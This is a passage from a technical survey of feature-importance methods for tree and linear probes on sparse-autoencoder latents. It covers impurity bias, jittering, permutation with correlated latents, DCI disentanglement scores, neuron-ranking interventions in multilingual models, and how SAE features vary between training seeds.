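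Most datasets are far from this limit. The proof relies on a quantity that grows like log log n, which is 1.9 for a thousand examples and 2.6 for a million. In the running example, by a rough calculation, the best of latent D's 999 chance splits would reduce impurity by about 0.0025. An on/off latent with no relation to refusal would average 0.0005. Both are far below A's 0.18. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of variables. In a table with 6,144 independent on/off noise latents, the highest-scoring one would typically reduce impurity by about 0.007, more than D.

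A bigger distortion appears once the tree has used up the real signal. Li and Melikechi analyse the model

Y = f(X) + g(Z) + ε

where X is continuous, Z is binary, ε is noise with variance σ², and all three are independent. They measure impurity by variance, which for a yes/no label is half the Gini impurity. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until all the outcomes in each leaf agree, so its reductions add up to the whole variance of Y, including the noise. Once the tree has split on Z, Z is constant in both branches and the tree can't use it again. Every later split therefore has to use X, even when only noise is left to fit. If the first split is on Z, the scores approach

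MDI(Z) → Var(g(Z)) and MDI(X) → Var(f(X)) + σ²

In the model Y = X + Z + ε, each term has a variance of 1 and X is normally distributed. The best single threshold on X removes only 2/π ≈ 0.64 of X's variance, so the tree splits on Z first and Z scores 1. X scores 2, of which 1 comes from its own contribution and 1 from the noise. X therefore receives 2/3 of the importance and Z receives 1/3, although they contribute equally to Y.

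The same arithmetic ranks latent D first in the running example. We can leave out B for now. The tree with splits on A and C reduced the impurity from 0.50 to 0.285, with scores of 0.18 for A and 0.035 for C. If the tree keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, it has to use D, because A and C are constant within each of the four groups. D therefore scores 0.285, or 57% of the total, although it is a random number. Nembrini and colleagues note that classification forests typically grow their trees this far. Stopping earlier, for instance with a minimum leaf size, reduces the problem.

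Li and Melikechi's remedy, jittering, adds a small random amount to every categorical variable. They draw it uniformly between −0.0001 and 0.0001, so categories coded as 0 and 1 stay clearly apart, but no two examples have the same value and every variable has n − 1 possible splits. After jittering, X and Z in the example above each receive half of the importance, because they share the noise equally. In the running example, A, C and D would each take about a third of the leftover 0.285, giving scores of about 0.275 for A, 0.130 for C and 0.095 for D. D would then rank last, though its score would still be well above zero.

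The test of the remedy used 200 simulated samples with 25 continuous and 25 binary predictors. Five of each type affected the outcome. The signal and the noise had equal variance. In half of the settings, each continuous predictor had a correlation of 0.71 with a binary partner. The effects of the continuous predictors were either linear or bell-shaped. The AUC here is the chance that a predictor with an effect scores higher than one without, averaged over 100 trials.

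| Method | Independent, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, jittered once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, jittered for each tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Random forest, impurity on held-out data | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
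| XGBoost, jittered once | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The plain forest had an AUC of 0.80 even though it regularly ranked all 25 continuous predictors above all the binary ones. A ranking that did this and otherwise made no mistakes would have an AUC of 0.75, because each active continuous predictor would rank above all 40 inactive predictors, and each active binary one would rank above only the 20 inactive binary ones. A researcher who kept the top ten predictors from such a ranking would miss every active binary predictor.

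Jittering made little difference to XGBoost's rankings, probably because XGBoost grows shallow trees by default and stops before fitting all the noise. The theorem about leftover noise applies to fully grown trees, so the depth of the probe's trees is the first thing to check if this bias is a concern.

The bias also appears in real data. Li and Melikechi predicted the 18-month survival of 306 bladder-cancer patients from 425 predictors. Cancer stage, which is known to matter for survival, was the only categorical predictor. Over 50 random seeds, its median rank was 36 with a plain forest and 1 with jittering. On a chemistry dataset with 41 predictors, they added a shuffled copy of each predictor as a decoy. A selection procedure based on the plain forest's scores kept an average of 14.7 decoys, all continuous, and none after jittering.

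### Sparse latents

An SAE latent lies between the two types because it is zero for most examples and takes continuous values for the rest. If it has k distinct positive values at a node, it allows k splits, one between zero and the smallest positive value and k − 1 among the positive values. The number of splits therefore depends on how often the latent fires.

Pooling widens the differences between latents in the number of possible splits. In 1,000 prompts of 150 tokens, a latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens has about 780 possible splits on its maximum activation per prompt, compared with about 15 for one that fires on 0.01% of tokens. Impurity importance should therefore favour frequently active latents over rarely active ones that have the same relation to the label.

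This is an inference from results on other kinds of data. Neither Strobl and colleagues nor Li and Melikechi simulated columns that are mostly zero and otherwise continuous. In their real datasets, Li and Melikechi treated any numeric predictor with more than 20 distinct values as continuous and didn't jitter it. Under that rule, many SAE latents would not be jittered. The closest evidence for the inference is the result for rare genetic variants, which is consistent with it.

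The size of the bias probably depends on the depth of the trees. By the same rough calculation as for D, a noise latent active in ten of 1,000 transcripts would typically reduce impurity by about 0.001 at the first split. D has 100 times as many possible splits but reduces impurity by only about 2.5 times as much, so frequent latents have a modest advantage in shallow trees. In deep trees, the rare latents soon become constant at most nodes, and the trees fit the remaining noise by splitting on the frequent ones.

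Jittering is a less obvious remedy here because a zero means that the latent is inactive. Integer-coded categories are 1 apart, and Li and Melikechi found that results hardly changed for noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. Many SAEs have no such gap between zero and the active values, since a latent's weakest activations can be very close to zero. Noise larger than these activations would mix active and inactive examples. Adding negative noise to the zeros alone would avoid this, because inactive examples would fall below zero while active ones stayed above it.

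Even so, the tree could then split inactive examples into those with a jittered value of, say, −0.00002 and those with −0.00007. Such a split would carry no information about the network but would count towards the latent's importance. Every rare latent would receive a share of the noise, as D does. The comparison between latents would be fairer, but a positive score would be even less informative. The table would also lose its sparsity, and 1,000 transcripts with 131,072 latents would require 131 million stored values. Across 33 ordinary datasets, jittering left the median prediction error of random forests unchanged, but none of those datasets had nearly as many almost empty columns.

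### Copies and split concepts

Latents that carry the same information cause a different problem, which equalising the number of splits doesn't fix. The running example shows this when B is put back and the two-level tree is built without D. A and B are identical, so they tie at the first split. If the software breaks ties at random, half the trees split on A and half on B. After either split, the other latent is constant within each branch, so it can't be used to split again. A and B therefore score 0.09 each instead of 0.18.

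With m identical copies of A, each copy scores 0.18/m, while C still scores 0.035 because every tree splits on it at the second level. With six copies, each scores 0.030 and C ranks first, although the network's behaviour and the probe's accuracy have not changed. These values are exact for an unlimited sample with every latent available at each split. In a real forest, random subsets of latents and sampling error would change them.

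The copies affect other scores differently. Mutual information and the difference of class means are computed separately for each latent, so all six copies keep their full scores. Shapley importance with refitting reduces every latent's share, including C's. With six copies, each copy has a share of 0.045 and C has 0.029, so each copy still ranks above C.

SAEs rarely produce exact copies, but they can split a concept over several latents, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note in their survey. Suppose an SAE replaces A with six narrower latents, such as one for weapons and one for drugs, each active in a different sixth of the transcripts where A was active. Splitting on any one of them at the start reduces impurity by only 0.016, so the tree splits on C first and C scores 0.08. If the tree then splits on all six, they share the remaining reduction of 0.135 and average 0.022 each. Prompt length,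 which has no influence on this model, would outrank every part of the concept the model uses to refuse.

Scoring each latent separately no longer solves the problem, because the class means differ by only 0.10 for each narrow latent, compared with 0.40 for C. A larger dictionary may split concepts more finely, so a concept's rank could depend on the SAE's size as well as on the network.

### Shuffling correlated latents

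Permutation importance has a different problem with correlated latents. Shuffling A while leaving B alone gives half of the transcripts a combination that never occurs in the data, with one latent active and the other inactive. The importance score then depends on the probe's predictions for these unfamiliar combinations.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

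To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated ten variables with values between 0 and 1 and an outcome equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. The first five variables had weights of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the rest had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all the variables were independent, random forests, small neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. They then gave the first two variables a correlation of 0.9. The forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above the variable with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked all ten correctly. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

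This happens because of how a tree predicts in regions without data. In a second simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Nearly all the training points lay near the diagonal, where the two variables have similar values. Shuffling x₂ moved many points towards the empty corners. A tree's prediction in an empty corner is the average of the training points in the same leaf, which may come from either end of the diagonal. The prediction can therefore change a lot when x₂ changes, which makes x₂ look important. A linear model extends its plane into the corners, so it doesn't have this problem here.

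*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) found that forests are more likely to split on correlated predictors when the trees are built, and that ordinary shuffling then gives these predictors an additional advantage.

In the running example, however, the copy lowers A's permutation score. Suppose that half the trees in a forest use A and C and the other half use B and C. After A is shuffled, it disagrees with B in half of the transcripts. In those transcripts, the effects of A and B cancel, and the averaged prediction follows C, which is right 70% of the time. In the other half, accuracy stays at 80%. Overall accuracy is therefore 75%, and A scores 0.05, compared with 0.30 when it had no copy.

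The score of 0.05 that ordinary permutation gives A is too high as a measure of what A adds to a probe that already has B, since A adds nothing and should score 0. It is too low as a measure of how much refusal-related information A carries, since A should then score as much as it did alone.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for whether shuffling has forced a forest to extrapolate. Researchers add a baseline column of random numbers to the table and train the forest. They then shuffle a latent's column and measure each shuffled example's average distance from the training examples that share its leaf in each tree. They repeat this with the baseline column shuffled instead. Because the baseline is independent of everything else, shuffling it shows how large the distance is without extrapolation. If the distances for the latent are larger than those for the baseline by more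 than chance would explain, the latent's permutation score is unreliable.

Shuffling A should trigger this warning. If the tree uses A, a transcript with A on and B off is grouped with training examples that differ from it in B, and if the tree uses B, it is grouped with examples that differ from it in A.

In simulations with 500 examples and eight features, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for the independent features was well above 0.5. The test also detected a pair that was dependent but uncorrelated (the sine and cosine of the same random angle). In another simulation, where six of the eight features belonged to correlated groups, ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, but conditional permutation ranked them first. TRIP flags the inflated scores in such cases but doesn't correct them.

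The test becomes unreliable in tables with many columns. With thousands of columns, all distances become similar, so disturbing one column barely changes them. Foote and Krizanc tested tables with 10 to 250 features and found that the p-values of dependent features rose steadily as the number of features grew. They work around this by compressing the columns into a few sparse components before testing, and in a prostate-cancer dataset they reduced 630 genes to seven components. A researcher with an SAE could do the same, but would then be ranking components, not latents.

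### Remedies and their costs

Several corrections for unequal numbers of splits take little compute. One is to build the trees as usual but recompute each impurity reduction on examples that the tree has not seen. D's chance splits don't carry over to new examples, so they no longer add to its score. In the simulations of Li and Melikechi, this performed nearly as well as jittering, but took 184 seconds for 8,000 samples and 50 predictors, compared with 15 seconds for jittering and 9 for a plain forest. Forests that choose splits by significance tests are much slower, taking 363 seconds for 1,000 samples, compared with 1.2 for a plain forest.

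Nembrini and colleagues correct the bias within a single forest. At each node, the algorithm draws candidates from the original variables and versions of them with shuffled rows. A split on an original variable adds to its score, and a split on its shuffled version subtracts from it. A variable unrelated to the outcome therefore scores zero on average, regardless of how many values it has or how common they are. The method scales to tables as wide as those from an SAE. On a genetic dataset with 364 people and 380,157 variants, it took 9 minutes, compared with 7 for ordinary impurity importance and 6 hours for permutation importance. Nembrini and colleagues recommend growing a separate forest for prediction, since splits on shuffled variables can reduce accuracy. They also warn that correlations between variables may still influence the scores.

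For correlated latents, the obvious remedies are conditional permutation and drop-and-refit, since neither evaluates the probe on impossible combinations. They are closely related. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that with squared error and an ideal probe, both estimate the same quantity:

E[ Var( E[Y | X] | X₋ⱼ ) ]

Here E[Y | X] is the best prediction from all latents, and X₋ⱼ is all latents except j. The formula gives the variance that remains in the best prediction when every latent except j is known. Dropping latent j raises the squared error by exactly this amount. Conditional permutation instead replaces the latent's value with a new draw from its distribution given the other latents. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the error rises by twice as much. Du and colleagues multiply by ½ to correct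 for this.

Both methods give A and B a score of 0 because each is fully predictable from the other. This is right for choosing the shortest list of latents for a monitor, but badly misleading for finding the latents behind refusal, because it puts the most informative pair at the bottom of the ranking.

Both methods also require a lot of computation. Foote and Krizanc report that conditional permutation for random forests becomes impractical beyond small datasets, and that repeated refitting can be impractical too. A common shortcut for conditional permutation predicts the latent from the others and adds a randomly drawn prediction error. This assumes that the errors have the same distribution regardless of the other latents' values. An SAE latent is unlikely to meet this assumption because it is never negative and is exactly zero most of the time.

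Scoring latents in groups solves the problem of copies more directly. If a researcher shuffles A and B together, so that they still match, accuracy falls from 80% to 50% and the pair scores 0.30. Removing both and refitting gives a score of 0.10. These match A's scores before it had a copy. *iLOCO* (2025) finds such pairs by adding the two latents' individual drop-and-refit scores and subtracting the score for dropping both. For A and B this gives 0 + 0 − 0.10 = −0.10. A clearly negative value indicates that two latents are important but interchangeable, while a positive value indicates an interaction, such as the exclusive-or pair. However, an SAE with 131,072 latents has 8.6 billion pairs, so the researcher first needs a shortlist.

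Choosing the groups is the hard part, because correlation across transcripts finds copies but can miss the parts of a split concept. In the example with six narrow latents, no two are active together, so each pair has a correlation of −0.09. Grouping latents by similar dictionary directions or descriptions might work better. Drop-and-refit works for the six narrow latents because they don't replace one another. Removing any one of them lowers accuracy by 5 points, while removing C doesn't lower it.

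Du and colleagues propose *disentangled feature importance* for when the goal is to credit every variable that carries a signal. The method first uses optimal transport to transform the variables into independent coordinates while keeping the overall displacement of the data small. It then scores each coordinate, where correlation can no longer distort the result. Finally, it distributes the scores among the original variables according to how strongly each variable responds to each coordinate. The method requires no refitting or conditional sampling.

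Suppose that, in a linear model, two normally distributed variables have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and only x₁ affects the outcome. Drop-and-refit gives x₂ nothing and x₁ 19% of the explained variance, because x₂ can replace the rest. The disentangled scores are about 60% for x₁ and 40% for x₂. They add up to the full explained variance, so the signal stays in the ranking, but x₂ gets a large score despite having no effect. Two exact copies would get half each. Du and colleagues say that the scores don't measure a variable's unique predictive value and that they depend on the chosen transformation. A researcher could use them to find a family of latents related to refusal, but not to decide which one to ablate.

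*Feature Importance* (2023) rejects single scores for exact copies, concluding that a variable's importance cannot be estimated when the variable is perfectly correlated with the others. The table below summarises the drawbacks and shows how each remedy treats A and B.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Result for A and its copy B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jittering | Unequal numbers of splits | Each gets half | 15 seconds instead of 9 (8,000 samples, 50 predictors) |
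| Held-out impurity | Unequal numbers of splits | Each gets half | 184 seconds on data of the same size |
| Corrected impurity (Nembrini and colleagues) | Unequal numbers of splits, rare categories | Each gets half | 9 minutes instead of 7 (364 people, 380,157 variants) |
| Conditional permutation | Impossible combinations | Each gets 0 | A model of each latent given the others |
| Drop-and-refit | Impossible combinations | Each gets 0 | A new probe for each latent |
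| Joint shuffling or removal | Credit divided among copies | The pair gets 0.30 or 0.10 | Finding the groups |
| Disentangled importance | Signal lost among correlated variables | Each gets half | Estimating the transformation |

With 131,072 latents, the approach that needs the least compute is probably to rank them by corrected impurity, group the top candidates and shuffle each group as a unit. Because the ranking divides credit among latents that duplicate a concept or represent parts of it, the shortlist needs to include many more latents than the researcher finally wants to inspect.

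## Comparisons of different probes on the same representation

When the correct ranking is unknown, as in a real network, a researcher can train different types of probe on the same table of latents and labels and compare the importance scores. Because the network and data are the same, any difference must come from the probes or from the method of computing importance.

### The DCI scores

Many such comparisons come from research on *disentanglement*, which aims to train networks whose latents each correspond to one property of the input, such as an object's colour or rotation. Researchers in this field mostly use synthetic or staged images because they know each image's true properties, or *factors*. Since 2018, many have used three scores proposed by Eastwood and Williams: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI).

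All three start from probes that predict each factor from the latents. Eastwood and Williams used random forests or the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty. Others use boosted trees. For example, *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) fits them to 10,000 examples and uses their built-in importance scores.

The scores form a matrix R with a row for each latent and a column for each factor, scaled so that every column adds up to 1. The disentanglement of latent i is 1 minus the entropy of its row:

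Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ × log_K Pᵢⱼ

Here K is the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, so it is 1 if each factor depends on a single latent. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

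In the running example, suppose the two factors are whether the model refused and whether the prompt was long. In the tree for refusal, A and C had rescaled impurity scores of 0.84 and 0.16. C is active exactly when the prompt is long, so a tree for length uses only C.

| Latent | Refusal | Long prompt | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.16 | 1 | 0.42 |

C's row becomes 0.14 and 0.86 after rescaling, with an entropy of 0.58. The weights of A and C are 0.42 and 0.58, so the overall disentanglement is 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.66.

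With SAGE in place of impurity importance, the refusal column becomes 0.67 and 0.33, and disentanglement falls to 0.46. With permutation importance based on accuracy, the column becomes 1 and 0, and disentanglement rises to the maximum of 1.00. All three cases use the same latents, data and fitted trees.

The settings of a single probe can matter too. The thesis *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that the lasso's coefficient strongly affected the DCI scores, and its author switched to unpenalised linear regression with permutation importance. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that even a perfect set of latents can score below 1 with boosted trees if one factor determines another, while a linear probe may give a different score. It also shows that a factor that no latent encodes drops out of the weighted averages, so omitting it does not lower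 them. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) nevertheless calls DCI with a random forest the best all-round metric, partly because forests can find nonlinear relationships, but adds that choosing the forest's settings and importance criterion takes some expertise.

### Raw pixels with a high disentanglement score

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu et al., 2023) compared three types of probe on two image datasets. MPI3D-Real has about a million photographs of a robot arm holding an object, which vary in seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and two rotation angles. Cars3D has about 17,500 rendered images of cars, which vary in three factors.

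Two of the representations were artificial and had known correct scores. "Noisy labels" are the true factors plus a small random error, so they are nearly perfect latents. "Linearly mixed labels" spread every factor evenly over all the latents and should score about 0. The others were the raw pixels, the 512 latents of an image classifier, and the ten latents of two autoencoders, a VAE and a β-VAE, which is trained with more pressure on the latents to be independent.

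The probes were neural networks, random forests of 100 trees, and random Fourier features, which pass the latents through many fixed random sinusoids and fit a linear classifier to the results. Eastwood and colleagues used Gini importance for the forests and SAGE for the other two probes. The disentanglement scores on MPI3D-Real were as follows.

| Representation | Neural network (SAGE) | Random Fourier features (SAGE) | Random forest (Gini) |
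|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Linearly mixed labels | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Image classifier | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

The probes give similar disentanglement scores for the artificial representations and the autoencoders but not for raw pixels. The β-VAE scores about twice as high as the pixels with the neural network probe, but less than half as high with the forest. Random variation is too small to explain this, since the standard deviations over three seeds were all below 0.05. Poor fit doesn't explain it either, because all the probes had an informativeness between 0.96 and 0.99 on pixels. On Cars3D the gap between the probes was smaller, with 0.53 for the forest and 0.39 for the neural network.

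An earlier poster by the same team, *On the DCI Framework for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2022), reported the same two scores for pixels on MPI3D-Real. It also reported a forest score of only 0.75 on noisy labels, which would mean that forests give nearly perfect latents scores that are substantially too low. The final paper raised this score to 0.93, close to the neural network's 0.97, so the two probes' scores still differ greatly only for pixels.

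Eastwood and colleagues don't explain the 0.84 specifically, but they say in their discussion that the choice of importance measure strongly influences disentanglement and completeness. Their design doesn't isolate how much of the gap is due to this choice, because the forest and the neural network differ in both probe type and importance measure. The two probes that use SAGE differ by 0.15 on pixels (0.22 and 0.37), so probe type also has some effect.

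The completeness scores suggest a partial explanation. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. The forest's completeness of 0.41 is equivalent to spreading the importance for a factor over about 12,288^0.59 ≈ 260 of them, and the neural network's 0.16 to spreading it over about 2,700. If a forest used 260 numbers chosen at random for each of the seven factors, the selections would rarely overlap, and disentanglement would be about 0.96. A forest that concentrates on a few of many interchangeable numbers can therefore make them look specialised. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Fourier probe spread its importance at least as widely as the neural network and still scored higher.

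Eastwood and colleagues also prove that, with as many latents as factors and under some further conditions, perfect scores imply that each latent is a function of one factor alone. One of these conditions is that a latent has zero importance only if the probe's output doesn't depend on it. Impurity importance satisfies this, but scores based on average performance, such as SAGE, may not, because a latent can help on some examples and hurt on others. The perfect score in the running example fails for a similar reason: the tree's probabilities depend on C, but its accuracy doesn't.

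### Loss-capacity curves

Probes can also disagree because one is too simple to extract the information. To check for this, Eastwood and colleagues train probes of increasing capacity, such as forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plot test loss against capacity. They summarise this *loss-capacity curve* with a score called *explicitness*:

explicitness = 1 − (area between the curve and its lowest loss) / (½ × capacity range × (baseline loss − best possible loss))

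The area includes only capacities up to the one at which the loss is lowest, so explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe achieves the lowest loss.

Suppose we use trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 and measure loss by the error rate. A tree that uses only latent A reaches its lowest error, 20%, at depth 1, so A's explicitness is 1, although its information about refusal is incomplete. The exclusive-or pair E and F has complete information, but the best tree's error is 50% at depth 1 and falls to zero at depth 2. The area is 0.25 and the denominator is ½ × 2 × 0.50 = 0.50, so the pair's explicitness is 0.50.

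In the experiments, noisy labels did well with the simplest probes, but the noise limited their performance, and other representations overtook them as probe capacity grew. On the linearly mixed labels of MPI3D-Real, even a linear probe had almost no loss. Explicitness was 1.0 with neural network probes but only 0.72 with forests, probably because a tree needs many splits on single latents to approximate a weighted sum.

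The size of the representation also affects probe results. When Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 5 and 500 latents on MPI3D-Real, explicitness measured with neural network probes rose from 0.74 for the smallest to 0.93 for the largest. A linear probe has more parameters when it receives more latents, and this alone may make information in a very wide SAE look easy to use.

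Explicitness also predicted how useful a representation would be. For 30 autoencoders, Eastwood and colleagues trained simple probes on 14 new tasks. With neural-network probes, average performance correlated at 0.96 with explicitness and 0.15 with disentanglement. With forests, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.80.

Someone comparing two importance rankings should therefore compare the probes' losses first. If a linear probe has a much higher loss than a forest, its ranking may omit latents because the probe couldn't use them. If the losses are similar, as they were on raw pixels, the rankings are more likely to disagree because of how the probes distribute credit.

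### Testing a ranking with another probe's classifier

Eastwood and colleagues changed the probe and its scores together, whereas Antverg and Belinkov separated the ranking of neurons from the classifier that tests it. Their study, first posted in 2021, covers M-BERT and XLM-R, two multilingual language models that are old and small by current standards. At the time, researchers usually ranked a model's neurons with a probe, then trained the same probe on only the top k neurons and used its accuracy to judge the ranking. High accuracy could then reflect a good ranking or just a good classifier.

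The task was to predict grammatical properties of words, such as gender, number and tense, from the 768 neurons of one layer. Antverg and Belinkov used nine languages, 13 properties and layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 settings, since not every language has every property. They compared three rankings:

- The *linear* ranking sorts neurons by their average absolute weight in a linear classifier.
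- The *Gaussian* ranking comes from a classifier that models the neurons' values for each label with a normal distribution. It adds one neuron at a time, always the one that helps this classifier most.
- The *probe-free* ranking sorts neurons by the difference of class means.

They also reversed each ranking and added a random one. They tested all seven rankings with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, using up to 150 neurons.

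In almost half of the settings, as one would hope, any classifier with any of the three proper rankings beat any classifier with the random ranking, which in turn beat any classifier with a reversed ranking. The other settings followed two patterns. In one, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even reversed ranking beat the linear classifier with its own best ranking, once the Gaussian classifier had enough neurons. In the other, the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear classifier, even with a random or reversed ranking, beat it.

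Both patterns come from the classifiers. The Gaussian classifier can memorise which words have which label, as its low selectivity (its advantage over a task with random labels) indicates. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, where pronouns and other small closed classes recur often, and most part-of-speech settings showed the pattern in which the Gaussian classifier did better. It fails when few informative neurons have roughly normal distributions, and it sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label. SAE latents are zero for most examples, so a normal distribution would fit them even less well.

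Swapping the rankings showed that a classifier's own ranking isn't always the best one for it. The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but less accurate for larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons why the Gaussian ranking does worse on larger sets. The Gaussian method checks every neuron for the first place, but each later choice depends on the earlier ones, so it considers a shrinking fraction of the possible sets. It also overlooks informative neurons whose values aren't normally distributed.

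All three rankings were still informative. Across the settings, each classifier did significantly better with a proper ranking than with a random one, and better with a random one than with a reversed one. The three top-100 lists also had more neurons in common in every setting than the 1.7 or so expected if each list were drawn at random from the 768 neurons. The linear and probe-free lists usually overlapped the most. The probe-free ranking was also the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, its top-100 lists for Spanish and French shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance.

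### Which ranking found neurons that the model uses

In the second half of the study, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and observed which word the model predicted. This test needs no classifier. They used English, Spanish and French, and counted a change as intended if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" instead of "makes" for tense.

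One intervention was ablation. The other, called *translation*, moves each neuron towards its average for the other label:

new value = old value + α × (average for the new label − average for the old label)

The multiplier α is largest for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to zero for the lowest.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 neurons of the probe-free ranking changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% of all predictions changed as intended. Ablating the same 50 neurons changed 1%, none of them as intended. In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could ablate about 400 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. When they ablated more, the model tended to predict common words or punctuation, and in some settings the reversed ranking worked better than the proper one. If ablating a neuron doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter,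 because other neurons may carry the same information.

With translation, the proper rankings always did best, and reversed rankings had no effect on the output. For each ranking, Antverg and Belinkov recorded the share of intended changes at the point where adding neurons stopped helping. In M-BERT, the probe-free ranking had the highest share in 19 of 24 combinations of language, property and layer, usually with fewer neurons, and the linear ranking did in the other five. The Gaussian ranking, whose classifier had often been the most accurate, never came first. The results were closer in XLM-R, where the probe-free ranking had the highest share in 11 combinations, the linear ranking did in eight, and the two tied in the other five.

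These results show that a ranking that supports accurate prediction isn't necessarily the best guide to what the model uses. They are weaker evidence that the best alternative is the probe-free ranking, which selects the neurons with the largest difference between class means. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to this difference, so the test changes the neurons chosen by the probe-free ranking more than those chosen by the other two. These larger changes may also explain why the probe-free ranking caused more unintended changes. A fairer comparison would move every set of neurons by the same total amount.

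### Removing the top latent and refitting

A probe may assign nearly all the importance to one latent even when others contain much of the same information. Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023), in *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, test for this with *latent decimation*. They train a probe to predict a factor, remove the latent with the highest importance score, train a new probe on the rest and repeat until one latent remains. If only the top latent contains the information, accuracy should drop sharply after the first removal.

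In the running example, the order of removal might be A, B and C. Removing A leaves accuracy at 80% because B is a copy of A. Then removing B reduces it to 70%, and removing C reduces it to chance. The first step would show that A isn't the only source of information about refusal.

Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to an autoencoder with eight latents, trained on synthetic vowels. The factors were the pitch, the rate at which it fades and three formants (the resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels). For each formant, their boosted trees gave a single latent nearly all the importance (99% for the first, 100% for the second and 98% for the third). The DCI scores suggested that the formants were well separated, but after Zhang and colleagues removed the top latent, new probes could still predict the factors with what they call decent accuracy.

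The order of the remaining latents was also unreliable. For the first formant, the initial ranking put latent 0 first, latent 7 second and latent 2 last. After latent 0 was removed, latent 1 ranked first. Latent 2 ranked first one removal later, and latent 7 only after five removals. This is probably because, once the boosted trees have used latent 0, the other latents can only reduce the small remaining error, so their scores are a poor measure of how much information each contains.

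Zhang and colleagues therefore propose filling the importance matrix with mutual information. For the first formant, this ranks latents 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 highest, in the same order that decimation removed them. On average, across several models with 8, 16 or 32 latents, the mutual-information ranking was closer to the decimation order than the boosted trees' ranking was. There were exceptions on image datasets for complex factors such as rotation, possibly because a network may need two latents together to represent an angle, and mutual information with single latents can miss such combinations.

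When Zhang and colleagues varied one latent at a time and decoded the result, each formant moved only with the latent that the boosted trees had ranked first. The autoencoder's decoder apparently didn't use the information about the formants in the other latents. The trees' highly concentrated importance scores were therefore misleading about where the latents encode the formants, but a fair description of what the decoder uses. This match can't be assumed, because the trees never had access to the decoder.

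### When the latents change as well

The comparisons so far change the probe and keep the latents fixed. With an SAE, the latents also depend on the training run, and another run on the same activations may produce a different dictionary. The top-ranked latent in one dictionary may have no counterpart in the other.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents for Llama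 3 8B shared 30%.

Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest match in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing description of a top-ranked latent is therefore no evidence that another SAE would contain it.

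Other results suggest that dictionary size matters a lot. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) repeats the matching test with SAEs of only 15 latents, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares three sizes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others.

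| Source | Model | Latents | Average share that recurs with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 32,768 | 55% |
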